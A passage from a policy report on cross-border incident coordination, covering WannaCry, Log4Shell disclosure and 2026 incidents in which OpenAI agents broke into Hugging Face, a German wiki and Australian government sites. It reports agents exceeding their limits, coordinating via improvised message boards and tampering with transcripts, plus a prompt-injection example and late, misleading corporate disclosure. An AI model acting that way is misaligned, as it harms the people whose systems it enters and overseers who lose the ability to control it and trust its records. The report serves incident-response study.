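### What changed after WannaCry

Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that WannaCry strengthened national cyber authorities. In England, the attack gave them better information. NHS Digital had alerted trusts to the necessary patch in March and April, but the government had no formal way of checking whether they had acted on the alerts. On the evening of the attack, the national bodies began demanding confirmation, and NHS Digital later built a website to collect it. The national bodies also set aside £21 million from existing computer budgets to improve security at major trauma centres.

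The attack increased their authority less. Before WannaCry, NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts and none had passed, but it couldn't order them to fix anything. According to the National Audit Office, it still couldn't after the attack. WannaCry gave the NCSC a good example of what its work with private companies could do, but the scheme through which it worked with Kryptos Logic was running before the attack.

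The EU's CSIRTs network was soon needed again. On 27 June 2017 NotPetya, destructive malware disguised as ransomware, began spreading through Ukrainian tax software. The Estonian team, then chairing the network, led the cooperation and briefed officials in Brussels on the network's behalf. ENISA's *EU operational cooperation under test for the second time* (2017) reports that the teams took part voluntarily and exchanged information securely and promptly. ENISA supports the network, so its account isn't independent, but using the network twice in two months must have made the third time easier.

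The larger European reforms are harder to credit to WannaCry. The Commission had been consulting governments about the EU's cybersecurity strategy since March, and an evaluation of ENISA was already under way, when it said after the attack that it would review the strategy and was looking at ENISA's mandate. WannaCry probably made it easier to win support for these plans, which contributed to the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. How the national teams should work together remained unsettled, and the EU's auditors still found this gap in 2026.

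## Log4Shell: joint work on a flaw in software used everywhere

Conficker and WannaCry both attacked Windows, so defenders at least knew which computers were at risk. In December 2021 they faced Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, free software that programmers had built into thousands of other products. Many owners of those products didn't know they had Log4j, so much of the joint work was finding it.

### What Log4j does and why the flaw mattered

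Most programs keep a log, a record of what they have done. When somebody signs in to a website, for example, the program may write a line with the time and the user name. Log4j writes these lines for programs written in Java. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit organisation.

Log4j could also insert information into a log line. A programmer put a marker in the line's format, and Log4j replaced it with, for example, the name of the account running the program. In July 2013 a user asked for a marker that could fetch information from other servers and supplied the code, which the volunteers accepted.

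In *What if Log4Shell were to happen today?*, Karwasz attributes the danger to the order in which Log4j processed log entries. It inserted the message before looking for markers, so it also obeyed any marker inside the message. An attacker could type a marker pointing to a server they controlled into the username box of a login page. When the program recorded the failed login, Log4j would fetch code from that server and run it. Somebody had reported the odd order of steps in November 2014, but the project classified it as a feature and added a setting to turn it off.

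An attacker needed no password and no help from anyone inside. Analysts at NIST gave the flaw 10.0 for severity, the highest score possible.

Apache doesn't know who uses its software. Programmers had built Log4j into components that others then used in larger products. A hospital's booking system might contain a reporting tool that contains Log4j, with no mention of Log4j in any of the hospital's contracts. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the main official study of the emergency, reports 28.6 million downloads in the three months before the flaw became public. Some organisations already had software bills of materials, which list a program's components and should have made the search easy, but none of those the Board asked had managed to use them to find vulnerable copies of Log4j.

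### From a private report to four patches

Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba, emailed Apache about the flaw on the morning of 24 November 2021. Chen described the problem, pointed to the faulty code and included a working demonstration. The volunteers discussed the report that evening, the night before Thanksgiving, and saw that it was serious.

By 30 November a proposed fix was on Apache's public code site, where the project normally worked. The volunteers adopted it on 5 December and prepared a trial release. They then began a vote, which normally takes 72 hours, on whether to release it.

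On 9 December, Chen wrote again to warn that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, had posted a partly blacked-out picture of an attack. Reports of real attacks soon appeared on Twitter. Apache found a problem in its trial version, prepared a new version, voted on it in seven hours and released it as 2.15.0 on 10 December.

Attackers may have had a small head start. One technology company saw somebody use the flaw on 1 and 2 December, apparently to test Chen's demonstration. Seifried (2021), in *Keeping up with log4shell aka CVE-2021-44228 aka the log4j version 2*, also reported signs of attacks on Minecraft players days before the announcement. The Review Board examined classified and public information and found no further evidence of attacks before 9 December. Its conclusion is probably more reliable than Seifried's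 account, written during the emergency.

Researchers around the world now examined Log4j closely and found more flaws, so Apache had to release three further versions.

| Version | Date the flaw became public | What the version fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | 9 December | The original flaw |
| 2.16.0 | 14 December | Another way for attackers to run their own code |
| 2.17.0 | 18 December | A way to make a program stop working |
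| 2.17.1 | 28 December | A way to run code by changing Log4j's settings file |

On 13 December, CISA (2021) was still telling administrators to install version 2.15.0 or use a workaround. A day later that version needed replacing too, so teams that had worked through the first weekend had to start again.

### How the release should have run

Coordinated disclosure is fairly simple when one researcher tells one company about a flaw. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) covers the harder case, in which a flaw affects many companies' products.

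Under these guidelines, the finder sends the software's maker clear evidence through a published address, and the two agree on a date to disclose the flaw. The maker then warns the companies that build on its software so they can prepare their own patches. It needs to know beforehand who these companies are and how to reach them securely. If there are too many to contact directly, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can pass on the warnings, and if several coordinators become involved, one should lead. Everyone keeps the flaw secret until the agreed date, an arrangement called an embargo. The makers then publish tested patches with advisories that people and machines can read.

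Secrets are hard to keep among hundreds of companies, so FIRST also describes a compromise in which the software's maker announces that an important patch is coming but withholds details that would help an attacker. The volunteers behind OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, did this in April 2016, five days before a release. Their users had time to find the affected machines and schedule the right staff.

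Chen and Apache at first largely followed FIRST's guidelines. Chen reported the flaw to the right address, supplied good evidence and told Apache when word of the flaw was getting out. But Apache then developed the fix in public, because it thought an embargo would be impractical with so many people using Log4j. FIRST advises makers not to reveal code changes before a release, because attackers can work out the flaw from them. Anyone could study Apache's changes for nine days, by Karwasz's count. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that BoundaryX, or someone connected with it, had discovered the flaw from the trial version, but BoundaryX didn't reply to the Board's questions.

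Apache also published no advisory with the trial version. A warning on 6 December would have given defenders four days to search for Log4j, but because the fix was already public, it would also have helped attackers find the flaw. Early warning therefore has to be combined with keeping the fix secret.

Holding volunteers to standards meant largely for companies with security departments is a little unfair. Seifried put the Apache foundation's 2019 budget at $2.26 million, and the foundation handled roughly 140 to 150 flaws a year. After the release, Apache posted the news on its website and two mailing lists and, according to Seifried, left the rest to others.

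Karwasz, who joined the project a month after the emergency and now chairs its governing committee, has described how the project would handle such a report today. The volunteers would work in a private area and immediately prepare a simple patch that removes the faulty feature, in case they couldn't agree on a better fix. They would vote in 24 hours. Karwasz expects a release in seven days instead of fifteen, with the fix visible for one day beforehand. The project has not yet tested these targets on a flaw this severe.

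### China's rules on reporting flaws

Chinese regulations issued in July 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Log4j wasn't Alibaba's product, but the Board read the rule as covering Alibaba products that contained it. On this reading, Alibaba should have reported the flaw to the ministry by 26 November. The Chinese government told the Board that Alibaba reported it on 13 December, 17 days late.

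Shortly before Christmas, Chinese and Western media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba from a threat information-sharing partnership because the company had reported the flaw too late. The Board could not confirm the reason. An official at the Chinese embassy in Washington read out a ministry statement that called Alibaba's discovery and report "worthy of recognition", then declined to answer further questions.

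The Board worried that if Alibaba had met the deadline, the Chinese government would have known about the flaw two weeks before there was a patch and could have used it to break into foreign systems. It also worried that if the government did punish Alibaba, other Chinese researchers might hesitate to tell foreign software makers about flaws. The Board also objected to a rule that stops people from publishing flaws during "major national events" without police permission, since this could delay a public warning.

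The Board was an American government body writing about a rival, and it found no evidence that Chinese hackers had used Log4Shell before 9 December. A ministry could also use early knowledge to protect its own country's hospitals. But even if the ministry means well, the embargo and the regulations still conflict. Under an embargo, the finder should tell nobody outside the agreed group, while the regulations may require the finder's employer to tell a ministry within two days. FIRST encourages coordinated disclosure "within relevant legal frameworks", which doesn't help someone whose law conflicts with the embargo. An AI institute with a similar legal duty would have to tell foreign partners about that duty before they sent anything secret.

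### Public lists of affected software

After 10 December, the Polish hospital from the earlier example would have wanted to know whether its booking system contained Log4j. It could ask the supplier, but so would every other customer. To let people share the answers, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NL) started a list on GitHub, a website where programmers store and edit code together. On 11 December, the agency warned that the list was "by no means complete" (NCSC-NL, *Install updates to address serious vulnerability in Apache Log4j*, 2021).

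NCSC-NL would normally have added affected products to its own advisory, but it expected far too many updates for that. NCSC-NL's *Log4shell vulnerabilities*, the front page of the collection, shows a list of products known to be vulnerable or safe, and folders for indicators of compromise, scanning tools and ways to detect or block attacks. The folders resemble the questions NCSC-NL was trying to answer as national coordinator, according to *Update Apache log4j2 remote code execution* (2021) by DIVD, a group of Dutch volunteers who scan the internet for vulnerable systems and warn their owners.

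Anyone could propose a change to the list through a pull request, which NCSC-NL staff had to accept or reject. The page credits 273 contributors, including the Dutch IT company Schuberg Philis, which published *How we survived the Log4J vulnerability in 2021*. In an early version of the page, NCSC-NL's *Log4j Vulnerability*, staff thanked people around the world for an "enormous" number of proposals and said they were working hard to process them.

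Corrections went through the same process as new entries. A supplier that found its product wrongly listed could propose a correction, and everyone could see the change. This worked only if somebody noticed the mistake. A supplier would probably ask for a correction if its product was wrongly listed as vulnerable. Wrongly listing a product as not vulnerable was more dangerous, because a hospital might read the entry and stop looking for the flaw.

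CISA opened its own list of affected products on 13 December, with help from NCSC-NL and the security researcher Kevin Beaumont. Its staff worked with researchers and suppliers to identify the products. CISA also gathered guidance from other organisations. It vetted some of these organisations by their reputation and earlier work, but in its hurry it also passed on unchecked material and told readers to verify it themselves.

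On 16 December, Seifried compared the two lists. NCSC-NL had dealt with 317 proposals and had 29 waiting, while CISA had dealt with 6 and had 13 waiting. Seifried thought the Dutch list was much better because it accepted contributions quickly. The count is a good measure of speed but not of accuracy, since GitHub also counts a rejected proposal as closed, and CISA had started later. The history of CISA's *log4j-affected-db* shows that CISA later put its entries into structured data files and generated the published lists from them. This removes inconsistencies in format but does not correct a supplier's mistaken claim that its product is safe.

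CISA also adapted a tool by the security company FullHunt into a scanner that organisations could use to test their web services. Infosecurity Magazine reported that CISA offered the scanner "as is". It covered only the first two flaws. According to TechRadar, researchers warned that scanners of this kind could miss vulnerable copies, so a clean result did not prove that a system was safe.

### Private exchanges and joint statements

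Some information was too sensitive for a public list. IBD, the response team shared by Dutch municipalities, contacted software suppliers on behalf of all the municipalities and sent out the answers every day (IBD, 2022). It also pressed suppliers who had ignored individual municipalities. IBD had no formal authority over the suppliers, but most cooperated. To handle the extra work, it moved advisers from its other teams to incident response.

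IBD also ran a shared online workspace and a daily question hour, and hundreds of people took part. They discussed some confidential information, such as suppliers' unfixed weaknesses, and IBD later worried that having so many participants had made a leak more likely. Some municipalities wanted firmer advice, such as an instruction to switch off a particular system. IBD preferred to let each municipality judge its own risks, but concluded that it needed a quick way to get municipal leaders' approval for stricter advice.

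In the United States, CISA used a new partnership with technology companies, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. Members shared 17 analyses of the threat days before publishing them, along with some material they never published. CISA set up several channels on the messaging service Slack, including one for exchanging indicators with companies and another for government agencies. One member told the Review Board that the channels had been especially useful early on.

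In Europe, ENISA gathered the advisories of the CSIRTs network's members on one public page, so a Portuguese analyst could see what the German or Polish team was recommending without visiting every team's website. NCSC-NL linked to the page from its own list. On 15 December the network, ENISA, CERT-EU and the European Commission also issued a joint statement.

A week later, CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency published a joint advisory with their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It gave technical details, workarounds and further resources. Apache had already released three of its four patches, so the advisory came too late for the first response. It was still useful, because defenders had received so many alerts, blog posts and tweets that they struggled to tell which to follow. Advice agreed on by several governments was also easier to present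 to a manager. But AI institutes that need to act within hours would do better to start with a shared list and agree on the wording of a statement later.

### The Review Board's study

President Biden had ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021 to study major cyber incidents, much as accident investigators study plane crashes. Its 15 members for the Log4j study came from government agencies and private organisations, including Google and Microsoft. They first met on 25 February 2022 and published their report on 11 July.

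The Board interviewed or requested information from nearly 80 organisations and individuals. Taking part was voluntary, and a few companies, including Apple, declined or didn't reply. The Board promised not to assign blame, which probably encouraged others to talk. It admitted that 90 days was too short to cover every industry and that organisations outside the United States might have had different experiences.

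The organisations that coped best already knew what software they had and could quickly get the right people working on the flaw, but few organisations could do this fast enough. The Board also thought that a security expert could have spotted the flaw in 2013, but the volunteers had no money for such a review.

One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, equivalent to about 18 people working full-time for a year. Other organisations put off important work, including fixing other flaws. Responders worked through weekends and the Christmas holidays, and the Board feared that exhaustion would drive some of them out of the profession. The Board had found no major attack, so none of this time went on repairing damage from one.

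The Board wrote, with some surprise, that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted. It knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure, though criminals used the flaw in several ransomware attacks in early 2022. Five days after the flaw became public, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit it. But many attempts came from researchers looking for vulnerable systems, and defenders often couldn't tell them from attackers.

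This judgement depends on poor data. Many organisations didn't record attacks through Log4j, few had to report them, and nobody collected the reports in one place. Even if the low figure is right, the Board's evidence doesn't show whether it is low because the response worked or because the danger was smaller than people thought.

The Board was more confident that the problem would last, calling Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" that might remain in systems for a decade or longer. Karwasz's figures support this. Half of Log4j's users had downloaded a patched version within 30 days, but three years later 20% were still downloading a vulnerable one.

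The report made 19 recommendations, from keeping better inventories of software to paying for the upkeep of free software. Uren (2022), in *Srsly Risky Biz*, praised the report's account of the emergency but found the recommendations very broad. That seems fair, as several of them are calls for further study.

### What became of the Board

In a review of its own work, the Cyber Safety Review Board (2023) asked for the structure, legal powers and money to make it "an enduring feature" of cybersecurity. It completed two more studies, on the hacking group Lapsus$ and on a Chinese break-in to Microsoft's services in 2023. It then began to investigate Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state-backed hackers who had broken into nine American telecommunications companies.

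The Board never finished that investigation. In January 2025, days into President Trump's second term, the acting homeland security secretary dismissed the members of every advisory committee in the department. Cybersecurity Dive reported that he cited "eliminating the misuse of resources" and a focus on national security. That May, four Democratic senators asked the department to re-establish the Board (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). Lawfare later reported that the administration had kept the executive order that created the Board but hadn't appointed new members.

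## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 were handled

In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI exceeded their limits several times and used other people's computer systems without permission. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Earlier in the year they took over a dormant German-language wiki. In June they accessed Australian government websites, but Australians did not learn of this until September. Nobody appears to have told the agents to do any of this, so all three cases seem to fit the American definition of an AI control incident.

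| | Hugging Face | German-language wiki | Australian government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Hugging Face | Unclear; OpenAI staff knew for weeks before the public did | OpenAI, while reviewing old training runs |
| Time to identify the source | Nine days from the start of the break-in | Unclear | Nearly eight weeks |
| Who told whom | Hugging Face told the police; OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, and also reported to the EU's AI Office | Unclear | OpenAI told four agencies between 10 and 24 September |
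| CSIRTs and AI institutes | None known | None known | One agency's own security team; Australia's AI Safety Institute heard after nine days |
| Who held the evidence | OpenAI had the agents' records, and Hugging Face had traces on its servers | OpenAI had the agents' records, and the posts were on the wiki | OpenAI had the agents' records, and the agencies had their own servers |
| When the public learned | 16 July (the break-in) and 21 July (its source) | 4 September, from Reuters | 23 September, from the Prime Minister |

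### Hugging Face and OpenAI compare notes

Hugging Face didn't know who had broken into its systems. Booth reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) that it went to the local police. It announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company, but only as a customer asking whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data.

OpenAI describes the following days in its technical report on the incident. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted the company to unusual activity in its own research systems. Staff traced the activity to agents taking a hacking test and began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert. They still saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored on an account at a third company, and contacted Hugging Face so it could replace them.

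Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Each company held part of the evidence, and they made the connection the same day they compared it. Server and account names are indicators of compromise that CSIRTs routinely exchange. If Hugging Face had already found these names by 17 July, a CSIRT that passed indicators between the two companies might have identified the source three days sooner.

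No CSIRT appears to have done so. OpenAI lists outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, two research organisations and the maker of the software in which the agents had found flaws, but no CSIRT or government body. On 23 July it was still unclear whether OpenAI had told the White House or the federal cybersecurity agencies. The FBI declined to comment to The National (2026).

OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to act. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led responders to the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service, so they took the service offline and preserved its storage. The next day the company told the software's maker about the flaw. The tests resumed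 on 7 July, four days before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at the time and didn't see the significance of the agents' communication. It accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Tracing the activity to a company test may have reassured the responders, because it seemed to rule out an intruder. When capable agents are involved, a team that finds the source inside its own company still has to find out what the agents have done outside it.

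Full containment took much longer than stopping the test. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of models, but they found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. A CSIRT could have helped Hugging Face search its servers, but only OpenAI could find and stop every copy of its unreleased model.

### The wiki incident

OpenAI handled the Hugging Face incident as a conventional security incident, but said it had treated the German wiki incident as misalignment, meaning that its agents had pursued their task in ways the company didn't intend. The agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on the wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI also said it had already disclosed similar cases.

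The public learned about the wiki from a Reuters story on Friday 4 September. OpenAI acknowledged the incident the next day and said that more transparency was needed (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). Nolan (2026) writes that unnamed employees had told Reuters they had known about it for weeks. Reuters also reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept it hidden while dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the legal team had discouraged an investigation.

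It isn't clear whether anyone warned the wiki's operators or a German CSIRT before the story appeared. The harm was probably much smaller than at Hugging Face, so a slower response would have been reasonable. But how OpenAI classified the incident seems to have affected whether outsiders heard about it at all. The agents in both cases had used shared message boards, and someone outside the company might have recognised the pattern if they had received reports of both.

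OpenAI promised to publish a disclosure framework within weeks and said it was working with dozens of regulators around the world. Other companies had also decided for themselves what to disclose. Anthropic revealed in July that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, which it didn't name. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

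### An email to Services Australia

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched its records of old training and testing runs for other cases. By 12 August its security team had documented that an agent had broken into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June. The company waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, which runs Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what happened next through emails and text messages tabled in parliament, set out in order.

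OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. at an address where the public could report security flaws. Staff found it almost 36 hours later, on Friday afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox. They began testing whether the flaw was real on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday. Services Australia has a security centre that operates around the clock, but nobody was watching this inbox overnight.

The email's wording may have added to the delay. It offered information about a "security vulnerability" and explained that a model had used it to read internal files. Staff treated the email like a tip from a researcher and checked the flaw first, and the agency's security chief told colleagues about "a potential vulnerability". Starting with the flaw is sensible in coordinated disclosure, when the finder has usually not broken in. But here an agent had entered the server nearly three months earlier,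 so staff should first have found out what it had done there.

It took nine days after the email for the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute to all hear, including about four days after Services Australia had confirmed the flaw. OpenAI caused most of the total delay, but the Australian government was also slow to tell the people responsible for dealing with the flaw.

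Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September and called it "obviously unacceptable". According to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026), he complained that OpenAI had told the government very late and had relied on a single email to a generic inbox. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a full account. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, the company apologised for the access and for its response, and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

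Waiting may not have made the account more reliable. The email of 10 September said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model did take login credentials. If so, the warning to Services Australia was misleading as well as late, since a security team has less reason to change credentials if it reads that none are involved. A short message in August saying that an agent had broken in and that the details were uncertain would have been more useful. EU law already requires hospitals to give this kind of early warning within 24 hours.

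OpenAI also told the other agencies one at a time. Victoria's health department heard on 10 September and the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales on 18 September. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a national statistics agency, heard on 24 September, the day after Albanese's announcement. OpenAI had thought the institute's case too minor to report because the access looked like ordinary public use. That may be right, but the same agent had tried to get non-public data from the institute just before it turned to Medicare, and knowing about the attempt would have helped an investigator understand the Medicare break-in.

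Once ministers learned of the breach, much of their attention went to publicity, and government staff worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. The government has since set up a taskforce, carried out a rapid review and planned AI safety legislation for 2027. OpenAI is setting up its own taskforce of outside local experts, who are due to propose better reporting rules by the end of the year. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from Australian lawmakers.

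### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the Hugging Face incident. Two came from METR, which tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They first arrived on 29 July, ten days after the alert, and spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. On 26 August they published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which describes what they were able to see.

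The researchers had far better access than most outsiders get. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI invited them back for two of the three visits because they had raised questions or pointed out gaps in the data. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for its analysis.

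The researchers needed those models because there was too much to read. They gave much of the work to AI agents they call "often-unreliable", and they warn that their data missed a small part of the activity. If an AI institute received the same files in an emergency, it would face the same problem with less time. Besides analysts, it would need a lot of computing power and a way to check what its own AI tools reported.

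Agents had also tampered, on a small scale, with about 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, so some of the evidence was false. Because intruders alter logs, CSIRTs look for a second record that the intruder couldn't reach. For an AI agent, the victim's server may provide that record, which is another reason for the developer and the victim to compare evidence early.

The investigation produced no findings on how well OpenAI had responded. It did not cover the company's own investigation or planned fixes. OpenAI also set the period under review, which ended on 13 July, before the alert and the contact with Hugging Face. Wijk and his colleagues could therefore explain why roughly 700 agents had joined the attack, but could not say whether staff should have stopped the test in June.

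OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It let the researchers publish thirty raw excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company had contained over a hundred. The researchers could say where they thought a redaction had removed something important. They admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this worry affected some of their wording. They stand by their conclusions, which are easier to trust because they disclosed this pressure. The pressure also shows the weakness of an investigation that depends on a company's invitation.

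METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. It wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data for similar behaviour, The Decoder reports. In a more thorough study, developers would remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. Such investigations could prevent a second incident but would be too slow to help in the first hours of an emergency.

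### The ten practices of October 2026

American agencies responded to the year's incidents with advice for developers. NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices in October, aimed mainly at organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. One of the authors is NIST's AI centre. In plain terms, the practices are:

1. Limit what agents can reach and do.
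2. Prepare staff and the organisation to respond.
3. Watch for unexpected activity.
4. Check that the monitoring works, and protect it.
5. Gather, keep and analyse evidence.
6. Stop unwanted activity.
7. Check and strengthen containment before agents resume work.
8. Work with those affected.
9. Tell the government.
10. Share information with the public.

OpenAI partly followed the fifth practice in its handling of evidence. It preserved the compromised service's storage on 5 July, and it could still reconstruct the June break-in in Australia almost two months later. Its analysis was weaker because the people in charge didn't learn the significance of the agents' messages. It also restarted the tests within two days, before it had found every way out, which is the mistake the seventh practice is meant to prevent.

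The eighth practice, on affected parties, depends on preparation. The agencies advise developers to set up a channel through which outsiders can report control incidents and send information. Hugging Face could have used such a channel at once if it had recognised an OpenAI server name in its logs. The advice covers messages to developers, but the Australian case shows that victims also need a contact address that someone checks for urgent messages at night.

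Telling the government about an incident is a separate practice from dealing with those affected. In Australia, OpenAI contacted a government agency, but only because the agency owned a website with a flaw. The officials responsible for national cybersecurity and AI safety heard much later. An AI institute can't offer help, or ask partners abroad for it, if only the victim's web team knows about the incident.

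The guidance also makes it harder for a company to keep an incident quiet by calling it misalignment. Its definition of a control incident applies whether or not the agents' actions affect an outsider. The wiki case and the takeover of OpenAI's internal service before 5 July would probably both qualify. But the practices are voluntary, and the agencies have left common severity scores to future work. Until those scores exist, two companies could follow the guidance in good faith and still disagree about which incidents were serious enough to report.

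### Reporting laws

No American federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agents have broken out, so the main legal duties come from states and the EU. Fischer and Presta compare these duties.

| Law | Deadline | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Already in force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |
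| Illinois's SB 315 | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | Already in force |

Any of the state deadlines would have required an earlier report in the Australian case. Counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August under a 72-hour rule and by 27 August under a 15-day rule. It wrote to Services Australia on 10 September. However, a report to an American state would not by itself have warned the Australian government.

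The California and New York laws probably wouldn't have applied anyway. According to Booth, they require disclosure only when an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the version the legislature passed would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the narrower law that the governor signed.

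A high reporting threshold spares small teams a flood of reports about agents that tried to get past an access control and gave up. But at the start of an incident, a company seldom knows how bad it will get. The agents' activity at OpenAI in June had no known outside victim, and two weeks later Hugging Face was dealing with a serious break-in. A law that applies only when there is a risk of mass casualties excludes smaller cases that responders could learn from.

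The EU's rule is broader, but it is less clear whether it covered the Hugging Face attack. The AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents", which include deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to property. The attack arguably caused none of these. The European Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. OpenAI reported the incident anyway. The AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation, which may soon clarify what developers must tell the EU.

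### Contact between countries

No international body appears to have coordinated the response to any of the three incidents. OpenAI and Hugging Face matched their evidence directly, OpenAI wrote to the Australian agencies separately, and the EU's AI Office opened its own case. Neither FIRST nor the AI institutes' network has a visible role in the published timelines. Australia belongs to the institutes' network, but its institute didn't know about the Medicare breach for the first nine days, so it couldn't have asked the other members for help.

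Contact at the political level was easier to see. Albanese announced the breach from New York on 23 September, the same day that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was there to brief the UN Security Council. By early October, both OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for global defences against AI threats, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Such defences could start with a list of people in each country whom developers should call when their agents break into a server there.

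## Which trust practices suit AI incidents

A contact list helps only if the people on it are willing to share evidence. Cyber responders built that willingness through practices that AI institutes could copy. They admit new teams when existing ones vouch for them, label what they share, disclose flaws on an agreed schedule, keep helpers separate from regulators and meet regularly before anything goes wrong.

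Carnegie Mellon University, the home of CERT/CC, has tried applying a CSIRT's methods to AI. Its AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) started work in August 2023, mainly for defence and national security organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* reports what its leaders, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, had learned six months after the team became fully operational. They thought AI vulnerabilities were cyber vulnerabilities and that existing procedures were mature enough to build on. But the complexity of AI systems made triage and diagnosis harder, and tools for finding the flaws weren't good enough yet. McIlvenny estimated that at least 20% of the team's structure would have to change.

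That 2024 judgement concerned weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. It doesn't easily cover an agent that exceeds its limits with no attacker involved. None of the lessons was about working with teams abroad.

### Evidence that only the company has

When WannaCry spread, a researcher could get a sample, run it on a test machine and see what it did. Outsiders can seldom do this in an AI emergency. They need the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to run it, logs to find out who used it, and transcripts of its instructions, actions and reasoning to find out what it did and why. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer has all of these, while a victim such as Hugging Face has only the traces on its own machines. *AI Security Priorities* notes that a few companies hold much of the most important security knowledge about advanced AI, and that there are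 few agreed rules for sharing it.

Sometimes the company doesn't have the evidence either. Microsoft warns that AI systems often keep few logs and delete them early to protect users' privacy, which makes it harder to find out later what data a model accessed. Companies have to decide before an incident how to balance privacy against the need for evidence, because they can't recover logs they never kept.

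The evidence may also be split among several companies. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) gives an invented example in which one company makes a model, another adapts it for call centres and a third deploys it. Somebody hides an instruction in the third company's FAQ, and the system starts telling customers that all returns are free. The first two companies find nothing wrong, and nobody has a record of the change. The third company stops the service without learning the cause. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026) describes a similar risk for electricity grids, where confusion over whether the AI supplier or the grid operator is responsible for what could delay the diagnosis.

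The Japanese institute sorts AI systems by observability (whether people can see what a system is doing) and controllability (whether they can stop or change it). If operators can stop a system but can't see what it is doing, they tend to shut down far too much. The guidance is a conceptual framework and all its examples are hypothetical, so it doesn't show that better records would have saved the call centre. But it does suggest two good questions for the first phone call: who can see what the AI is doing, and who can stop it?

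In most control incidents, the answer to both questions is the developer. The answers are different for a model with open weights, which anyone can download. An institute in Kenya could study such a model without asking permission, but nobody would have a central record of its users or be able to switch off every copy.

Institutes could ask developers of hosted models to promise in advance to send a small first package of evidence. Developers would name the model and version, the period in question and the outside addresses the agents had contacted. They would also say whether any copies were still running and who held the full records. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that developers want similar details when outsiders report flaws, because people reach the same model through many different products. The package would contain no weights and little that a competitor could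 use, so a company should be able to send it within hours. Outsiders would still have to trust the company's selection of evidence, as the METR and Redwood researchers did at OpenAI.

### Admission by sponsors

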